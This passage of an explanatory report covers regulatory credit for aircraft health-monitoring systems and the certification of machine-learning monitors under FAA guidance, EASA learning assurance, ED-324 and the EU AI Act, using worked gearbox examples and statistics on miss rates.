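Rajamani gives the example of an engine with a magnetic plug that technicians check every 100 hours. The manufacturer adds a sensor that continuously estimates the amount of metal in the oil. In the hybrid, the airline responds to the sensor's alerts and checks the plug only every 500 hours. In the full alternative, it stops checking the plug.

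The hybrid's two protections are less independent than they appear. Both depend on metal in the oil, so both could miss a crack that sheds very little of it, like the one that destroyed the EC225 helicopter LN-OJF.

In the United States, an airline needs its own authorization, called D302, to replace an inspection with monitoring, even if the manufacturer's monitor is already approved. The FAA explains how to get it in Advisory Circular 43-218, which it issued in July 2022 and last updated, with editorial changes, in December 2025. The circular is guidance, and airlines may propose other ways to comply.

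The airline must notify the FAA at least 90 days before using the credit, and must identify the fleet and how it will use the data. The monitoring system must have design approval for credit, so an airline cannot earn credit just by running its own model on recorded flight data, however accurate the model is.

If data are missing, technicians may have to go back to the manual task. The airline remains responsible even if another company runs the monitoring, and it should track parts that move between aircraft with and without the monitor. No monitor may replace the inspection of a "required inspection item", which is work that a second person has to inspect because a mistake could endanger the aircraft.

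None of these documents gives a general rule for how much evidence is enough. SAE's *A Process for Utilizing Aerospace Propulsion Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit*, an industry standard for engine monitoring, leaves that decision to the manufacturer and the regulator. *Regulatory Aspects For Health Management In Aviation*, a presentation from the German Aerospace Center, found that each existing guideline covers only part of the process from sensor to maintenance decision.

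### What regulators have approved

Public examples of credit are few and narrow. Aerossurance's *Helicopter HUMS Maintenance Credit* reports that Sikorsky used HUMS data for one-off life extensions for individual main rotor hubs. Rajamani cites two uses of structural monitoring by Delta's maintenance arm on Boeing 737s. One covers the aft pressure bulkhead, the wall that seals the rear of the cabin, and the other relates to the installation of Wi-Fi antennas.

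The rotor hub extensions were probably based on records of how each helicopter had flown, not on a search for damage. The Airbus engineers' plan for aircraft structures also starts with recorded use and adds sensors that detect damage later. Credit for recorded use is easier to justify because an operator can check the records against flight logs, whereas a crack that a monitor misses may leave no record to check.

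Teubert and colleagues consulted 24 experts from industry, universities and government for their 2023 study of barriers to predictive maintenance. They concluded that nobody had yet worked out how to show regulators that predictive maintenance does not make failures more likely, and that learned models made this especially hard. Some experts had seen models do well in a laboratory and poorly in operation. The study also found that the process for setting airline maintenance schedules did not yet take advantage of predictive maintenance.

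Rajamani, who works on SAE's standards, is more optimistic. He argues that the recent guidance will make it harder to claim that regulators oppose health monitoring. But he notes that most existing monitoring functions do not affect safety, so companies could introduce them without much regard for the regulations.

### The case for granting credit sooner

Human inspectors miss damage too. Engineers often rate an inspection method by the crack length it finds at least 90% of the time, with 95% confidence, so inspectors may still miss up to one in ten cracks of that length. In 1989 a fan disk burst in an engine of a United Airlines DC-10, and more than 100 people died in the crash at Sioux City, Iowa. The NTSB found that the airline's inspectors had failed to detect a fatigue crack in the disk.

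Inspections can also introduce faults. In 1983 technicians checked the magnetic plugs on all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 and fitted replacements without their rubber seals. The oil leaked out in flight, and for a time none of the engines was running. The crew restarted one and landed safely in Miami.

Better monitoring could benefit helicopters most. Their rotor and drive systems can contain more than a hundred critical parts, and the failure of any one could be catastrophic, according to EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2024/009/R* (2024). EASA expects that greater use of vibration monitoring will reduce maintenance errors and perhaps find faults earlier. It identified no drawbacks to its new guidance.

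How good a monitor has to be depends on how well the old inspection worked. In the gearbox example, technicians used to check the plug three times in the 300 hours before a failure. If each check misses 10% of damaged bearings and the misses are independent, all three together miss 0.1%. The new schedule guarantees only one check, which misses 10%. To keep the combined miss rate at 0.1%, the monitor can miss at most 1% of damaged bearings, and it would have to detect about 300 faults in a row to show this.

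But technicians may tend to miss the same bearings each time, for instance because some shed very little metal. If the three old checks together missed 5% of damaged bearings, the monitor could miss up to half of them without making the gearbox less safe, provided that its misses were independent of the technicians'. Five successful tests would show that it misses no more than half. The same monitor could therefore clearly improve safety if it replaced one inspection but be dangerous if it replaced another, so operators should measure how much the old inspection misses before they give it up.

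### The case for caution

A monitor can detect a fault and still fail to prevent an accident. ReMAP, a European research project on condition-based maintenance that began in 2018, asked ten specialists from the KLM airline group what could go wrong. Bieber and colleagues linked 12 of the resulting hazards to the staff who turn alerts into maintenance tasks, ten to mechanics, and only seven to the team that would run the models. For example, the staff assigning tasks might stop reading new alerts once they had scheduled a repair, and mechanics might inspect less carefully because they trusted the monitor.

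Bieber and colleagues found several of these hazards in an incident on 29 April 2017, when a Boeing 787 flying from London to Delhi lost cabin pressure and made an emergency descent. Ten days earlier, the monitoring system had reported a leak after mechanics replaced a part of the right air-conditioning system. The alert returned on all 15 flights that followed. Staff had scheduled a check with a deadline six days after the incident. They had seen the same alert come and go on other aircraft and doubted it. On the morning of the flight, an engineer deactivated the left air-conditioning system, as the rules allowed, so the aircraft departed with only the suspect right system working.

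Monitoring can also create extra work. The KLM specialists warned that more unscheduled repairs would give mechanics more chances to make mistakes, offsetting some of the benefit of fewer inspections. EASA's target for a new vibration monitor is less than one false alarm per 1,000 flight hours. In the gearbox example, the credit removes six plug checks every 1,000 hours. If one false alarm in that period led mechanics to remove a healthy gearbox, monitoring would add more work than it saved, because removing a gearbox is a far bigger job than checking a plug.

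Operators can also come to rely on a monitor that has no credit. EASA wants the manuals for such systems to state that installing them brings no safety benefit. In comments EASA published, a HUMS maker objected that this statement "promotes a falsity", because the data can prompt maintenance before a serious failure. The objection is fair, since a monitor without credit can still find real faults, but EASA's wording may discourage staff from relying on one that nobody has tested for that purpose.

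## What do the new rules for machine learning require?

A manufacturer that wants maintenance credit must show that its monitor detects damage, whether or not the monitor uses machine learning. New rules for learned models would also require evidence of how developers chose the data, trained the model and tested it. Few of these rules are binding yet. EASA has published detailed guidance and a first regulatory proposal, an international standard is behind schedule, and the FAA is working case by case.

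### Why ordinary software assurance does not fit

Developers of aircraft software usually follow DO-178C, a standard that both the FAA and EASA accept. They write down what the software must do, for example "raise an alert if the oil temperature stays above 120°C for five seconds". They break each requirement into smaller ones, write code for each, and record which requirement each piece of code serves. Code that serves no requirement may do something nobody intended. Developers also measure how much of the code their tests run, because code that no test reaches suggests that a test or requirement is missing.

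Tracing code to requirements and measuring test coverage don't reveal much about a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a network's behaviour comes from numerical weights that people cannot interpret. A network with 10,000 weights might need only a few dozen lines of code to run, and developers could trace every line to a requirement, but no single weight corresponds to a requirement such as "detect a damaged outer ring". Every input also exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can give 100% coverage.

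A detailed requirement is also hard to write, because nobody can list every way a damaged bearing might change the vibration at every speed and load. The training examples take its place. If the examples leave out one kind of damage, the network can pass every check of its code and still miss that damage.

A joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation equipment, set out these gaps in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). It concluded that existing methods were not enough on their own. Developers still need DO-178C for the code that runs the model, but they need other methods for the data and the training.

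### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA asks developers for learning assurance, which is planned evidence that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The evidence must also show that the model performs well enough, including on new data and when its inputs change slightly.

Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V, working down the left side from the system's requirements to the code, then up the right side through tests of larger and larger parts. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W. Developers therefore check the model twice, first after training it on their own computers and again after installing it on the equipment that will run it.

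Suppose a manufacturer develops a neural network that receives vibration recordings from a helicopter gearbox. After each flight, the network gives a maintenance engineer the probability that the outer ring of one bearing is damaged.

The manufacturer first describes who will use the system and for what purpose. It then describes the conditions in which the whole system will work, such as offshore flights in air between −20°C and 40°C. The **operational design domain** describes the conditions for the model alone in more detail. In this example, it might cover shaft speeds of 97% to 103% of normal, engine torque of 40% to 100%, oil at 50°C to 110°C, and one type of sensor in one position. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), it should also state how often each condition occurs. The manufacturer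 must decide what happens outside these limits. If a recording comes from a flight at 30% torque, the system could give no answer and leave the scheduled inspection in place.

**Data requirements.** The manufacturer sets standards for the data, including how complete they must be and how many labels must be correct, and checks the data against them. Suppose it divides speed, torque, oil temperature and air temperature into five bands each, which makes 625 combinations. Ordinary flights could supply recordings of healthy bearings for most of these. Engineers could also run 12 damaged bearings on a test rig in every combination, which would give 7,500 recordings of damage. Those recordings would cover every combination but would come from only 12 damaged bearings.

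The manufacturer also splits the data into training, validation and test sets, keeping all recordings of each bearing in the same set to avoid leakage.

**Training.** The manufacturer must record the network's design, the data, the settings and the software versions, so that engineers can trace a later problem to its source. It must also identify the training software, and must qualify that software if it wants to use it as evidence. EASA prefers developers to rely on the training software as little as possible and concentrate on checking the finished model.

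According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's guidance concentrates on supervised learning, in which every training example has a label, and does not yet fully address unsupervised learning. This is a drawback for health monitoring, because unsupervised autoencoders trained on healthy data are among the few designs that need no examples of faults.

**Generalisation.** EASA wants a number for how much worse the model could be on new data than in development. If the manufacturer tests the network on n independent faults that played no part in training, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives, with 95% confidence:

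true miss rate ≤ measured miss rate + √(ln 20 / 2n)

If it measures the miss rate on the training faults instead, it has to allow for every network that training could have produced. With M possible networks, the formula becomes:

true miss rate ≤ measured miss rate + √((ln M + ln 20) / 2n)

A network with 10,000 weights, each stored in eight bits, has 2⁸⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible versions.

| | Measured on separate test faults | Measured on the training faults |
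|---|---|---|
| Margin with 300 faults | 7 percentage points | Over 100 percentage points, so useless |
| Faults needed for a margin of 1 percentage point | About 15,000 | About 277 million |

Theory can give tighter bounds for some models, but testing on separate faults is far more informative here. If the network misses none of 300 test faults, the exact binomial calculation tightens the upper bound on its miss rate to 1%.

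**Robustness.** The manufacturer next changes the inputs slightly to see whether the answer changes. Suppose a damaged bearing scores 0.62 and the alert threshold is 0.5. If a 5% loss of sensor sensitivity lowers the score to 0.48, normal ageing of the sensor could hide the damage. The tests should also include electrical noise, a loose sensor and missing data. Researchers are developing mathematical methods that can prove that no change below a certain size alters the answer for a given recording. Such a proof would not help if the network had misdiagnosed the original recording.

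EASA's MLEAP research project looked for practical ways to carry out these steps. It studied whether data are complete and representative, how to guarantee generalisation, and how to test robustness. The researchers assessed methods on complex aviation examples and proposed a general procedure for following the W, according to EASA's (2024) announcement of the final report. The results also feed into EASA's rulemaking and the international standard.

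**Implementation.** A network often changes when developers move it from the training computer to the equipment that will use it. For example, they may round its weights to save memory, which could lower a score from 0.503 to 0.497 and remove an alert. The manufacturer must document such changes and show that they do not make the model worse. The simplest check is to rerun the whole test set on the final equipment. If the operator replaces that equipment, somebody must work out which checks to repeat, because the approval does not automatically carry over.

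EASA distinguishes explanations for developers and auditors from those for users. A maintenance engineer might see which vibration frequencies raised the network's score, while an auditor would need to know why the network uses those frequencies. If nobody can fully explain the network, EASA expects other safety measures to compensate.

Once the monitor is in service, the system records data so that the manufacturer can check its performance and investigators can use the records after an accident. Somebody still has to inspect some of the gearboxes that the network classified as healthy, or missed faults will go uncounted.

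### Approving an updated model

EASA and the FAA both plan to start with models that stay fixed after approval. The FAA calls these "learned" AI, as opposed to "learning" AI that keeps changing in operation. The satellite monitor that retrained itself every month would therefore be a poor candidate for early approval on an aircraft.

A manufacturer can still retrain a model in its own offices and submit the new version, but the weights will be different, so much of the old test evidence no longer applies. The new version may also miss faults that the old one found, even if its overall score is better. Suppose the old gearbox model missed 12 of 300 test faults and the new one misses eight, including three that the old one also missed. The new model finds nine faults that the old one missed, but misses five that the old one found. If all five occurred at low torque, helicopters that often fly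 at low torque would lose protection. Comparing the two versions fault by fault would reveal this.

Developers also need new test faults for later updates, because repeatedly choosing the version that does best on the same 300 faults gradually fits the model to them. Frequent updates help a model keep up with changing conditions, but a fleet may not produce enough damaged bearings to test each update properly.

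### Levels of AI and levels of danger

In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sorts AI systems into four broad levels by how they share work with people. The examples here are invented.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information with no link to a decision | Software sorts vibration recordings for an archive |
| 1 | Supports a person's analysis or decision | A monitor gives a probability of damage and an engineer decides |
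| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | A system books an inspection, which a planner can cancel |
| 3 | Works with little or no human intervention at the time | A system clears a helicopter for flight without review |

Danger is reflected in the software assurance levels rather than in these levels. A Level 1 monitor could need assurance level A if an engineer relies on it to rule out damage that would destroy the helicopter.

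EASA will not initially accept learned components at levels A and B, so a learned monitor could not replace plug checks for a critical helicopter bearing. For now, a manufacturer would have to base the monitor on conventional software, such as a fixed limit on the vibration at the bearing's fault frequency.

### When a tool needs no qualification

Many maintenance models are tools that airlines and maintenance companies run on office computers, separate from the aircraft. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA says that such a tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. If staff rely on an output in safety-related work without that check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. DO-178C treats software development tools in a similar way.

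Fully verifying a health monitor's outputs means inspecting every component it monitors, including those for which it reports no fault. In the earlier example of 1,000 gearboxes, the monitor reported faults in 20 and nothing for the other 980, two of which had damaged bearings. If technicians inspect only the 20, they verify 2% of the outputs and find neither of the missed faults. An airline that already inspects all 1,000 and uses the monitor only for extra information has a good case for leaving it unqualified, but an airline that wants to skip inspections does not.

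Looking at the monitor's own display would not count as an independent check. According to the conference paper, "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

The position is sensible but not yet a rule. The paper says what the aviation framework "should" do but leaves each part of aviation to work out a risk-based test. Waller's November 2025 presentation in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists trustworthy AI tools as a separate line of work within a phase that runs until 2027.

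### Where each text stands

EASA's main guidance is still Issue 02 of its concept paper. EASA can apply that issue's objectives to an individual project through special conditions. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03, which adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and symbolic AI (reasoning from stated rules and facts).

NPA 2025-07 is the first actual proposal for rules. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the EU AI Act. It covers systems that assist or cooperate with people. A second proposal will apply this general framework to individual parts of aviation, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes regulatory specialists at the training company CAE, who say the first proposal sets high-level requirements instead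 of amending the existing rules for each sector. A maintenance organisation therefore cannot yet tell from NPA 2025-07 exactly what its own approval will require.

The international standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, after a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The standard missed that target. EUROCAE's annual report that month (2026) still listed it as under development, and the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, shows it as a draft with a new target of 31 December 2026. A companion document of worked examples has been delayed by about a year, to June 2027.

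| Text | Date | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Published, not binding |
| EASA concept paper, proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026 | Comments closed on 12 August 2026, still called "proposed" |
| NPA 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | Comments closed on 10 March 2026, EASA's responses awaited in September |
| Second EASA proposal | No date | Still to come in September 2026 |
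| ED-324/ARP6983, Issue 1 | Planned for June 2026 | Draft, now planned for 31 December 2026 |
| FAA roadmap | 2024 | Published as a strategy, not as detailed rules |

The first issue of ED-324, which is not yet published, will cover only supervised models that do not change in service, and only at assurance levels C and D, so some health monitors will fall outside it. It is written for equipment on aircraft and in air traffic management, not for an airline's office tools. It also leaves out information security and human factors, which the committee is studying separately.

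The first approvals are also likely to come from elsewhere in aviation. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, names systems that warn pilots of a runway overrun and systems that detect other aircraft.

### The FAA's approach

The FAA's 2024 roadmap sets out principles rather than detailed requirements. Under these principles, developers should use existing safety processes wherever these work, begin with functions where an error would do little harm, and expand as experience grows. The FAA also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility has to stay with the people who design the system. The FAA settles new questions project by project, in documents called issue papers.

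The best-documented case is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. Collins replaced a computationally demanding algorithm with a small neural network. It gave the FAA a description of the network, the operational design domain, the training data and process, and the test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed in an approved issue paper on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules. The function needed only assurance level D because a pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

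This is a useful precedent for paperwork but a weak one for fault detection. Collins had an algorithm that could calculate the right altitude for as many test cases as it wanted, but no algorithm can supply the true condition of thousands of bearings.

In meetings with industry, the FAA has since listed the properties it expects developers to measure in a finished model. Bezzecchi and colleagues report six: how closely outputs match the expected ones, how the model behaves inside and outside its design domain, its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small changes, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. For the gearbox model, the expected error would have to include a miss rate, and with only 12 damaged bearings, the confidence would be low.

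### Are maintenance tools high-risk under the EU AI Act?

Most are not. Even for those that are, most of the Act's obligations would not apply directly if they are part of an aircraft, a train or a road vehicle.

Under Article 6(1) of the EU AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that is covered by the laws listed in Annex I and must be assessed by a third party. As adopted in 2024, the Act defined a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The second part of this definition was broad enough to include many fault monitors, because a missed fault can endanger people.

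In 2026 the EU narrowed the definition in an amending law known as the AI Omnibus. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) contains the text that the European Parliament adopted. According to its recitals, which explain the law's purpose, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems meant only for purposes such as service efficiency, performance optimisation or assisting users do not count. Working inside a regulated product does not by itself give a system a safety function.

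A tool that an airline buys to avoid cancellations therefore does not become high-risk just because it analyses engine data. A monitor built into a helicopter to replace a safety inspection is much more likely to count as high-risk, because its purpose is to prevent an accident. Software on an airline's office computer is a less clear case, because it qualifies by this route only if it is a component of the regulated product.

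The new definition depends heavily on the provider's stated purpose. A company could sell a monitor to improve punctuality, and airline staff could gradually come to rely on it for safety. That reliance alone would not change the monitor's classification, so aviation rules would have to deal with the reliance.

Annex I also has two sections, and which one lists a law matters more than the definition. Section B contains the laws on aviation, railways and motor vehicles. Article 2(2) exempts high-risk systems under those laws from most of the Act, and the Omnibus recitals confirm that such systems are "for most purposes, not directly subject" to it. Instead, the law for each sector will eventually include matching requirements on subjects such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy.

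For aviation, Article 108 makes that connection by amending the EU's basic aviation law so that new rules on AI safety components must take the Act's requirements into account. EASA responded with NPA 2025-07. The annex's entry for aviation, as adopted in 2024, was narrower still and referred to the design, production and sale of unmanned aircraft.

The Act's second list of high-risk uses, in Annex III, includes safety components used in managing road traffic and in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity, but not the maintenance of aircraft, trains or cars.

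The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It also moved the start of the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, for products under Annex I. For a gearbox monitor, the relevant date is when EASA's own rules take effect, and EASA has not finished writing them.

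### Cars, trains and spacecraft

Software standards in the other industries were also written for explicit requirements, which creates the same problem. For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults in electrical and electronic systems, and grades them by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could control it. But a battery monitor can miss a short circuit even when its hardware and code work as designed, because its training data contained nothing similar. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, addresses this gap by covering the safety of AI throughout its development and use. SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026) adds methods for testing such systems, but contains no mandatory requirements.

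In 2023, Europe's current railway software standard, EN 50716, replaced separate standards for signalling and for trains. Like DO-178C, it requires stricter development where a failure would be more dangerous. A developer can apply it to the code of a hot-bearing monitor, but needs further evidence for its trained model.

The European space industry has a machine-learning handbook, ECSS-E-HB-40-02A. Because it is a handbook, it gives advice, not requirements. A space agency that wants to make part of it compulsory has to write that part into a project's contract.

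### Criticism from industry and researchers

Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety* reports that companies are assessing whether compliance could slow development or weaken their competitive position. EASA responds that the effort should be proportionate to the risk and to how much people rely on the system. This would spare an airline much of the work if it uses a model only to order spare parts. A small company whose model replaces an inspection would still have to do that work, because lives would depend on its product.

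Bezzecchi and colleagues are more concerned about duplicated work. EASA started with general guidance and the FAA with individual projects, so a manufacturer may have to prepare different evidence for each. They fear that this could make some useful systems too expensive to introduce. They recommend finishing the joint standard (ED-324), running joint pilot projects and using the existing agreement under which the two authorities accept each other's findings. ED-324 has been delayed, so the first recommendation will help less in the short term. EASA was already worried that the standard would come too late to support its rulemaking.

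Researchers complain instead that the guidance sets goals without explaining how to reach them. Werner and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center found that EASA requires an operational design domain but gives developers little help in defining one. They propose a method based on tables and tried it on a neural network for avoiding collisions between aircraft, where it produced a more detailed domain than earlier attempts at the same problem. The method should help with conditions that engineers can measure, such as torque and oil temperature. It would help less with a gearbox's unknown defects, because engineers can't list a kind of damage in a table before they know it exists.

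The FAA believes the draft of ED-324 puts too much weight on how developers work and too little on evaluating the finished model. A team could follow every step and still produce a model that misses too many faults. The committee's presentation partly answers this objection by describing the draft as based on performance and on limits for acceptable error.

Health monitoring needs both a test of the finished model and records of how it was developed. Only the test measures the miss rate directly, but its result means little if recordings of the same bearings appeared in training, and only the development records can show whether they did. The records cannot make up for a shortage of faults. If the model detected the damage in all 12 of the damaged bearings available, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate would still be 22%, even if the development process was flawless and the manufacturer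 used other damaged bearings for training.

EASA's refusal to consider assurance levels A and B can also be criticized, because it keeps learned models away from the failures that kill the most people. A model that found even half of the cracks that existing monitors miss could save lives. But the refusal does not prevent an operator from adding such a model while keeping every inspection, and in that role even an imperfect model can give an earlier warning. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect EASA to revisit the limit as assurance methods improve.
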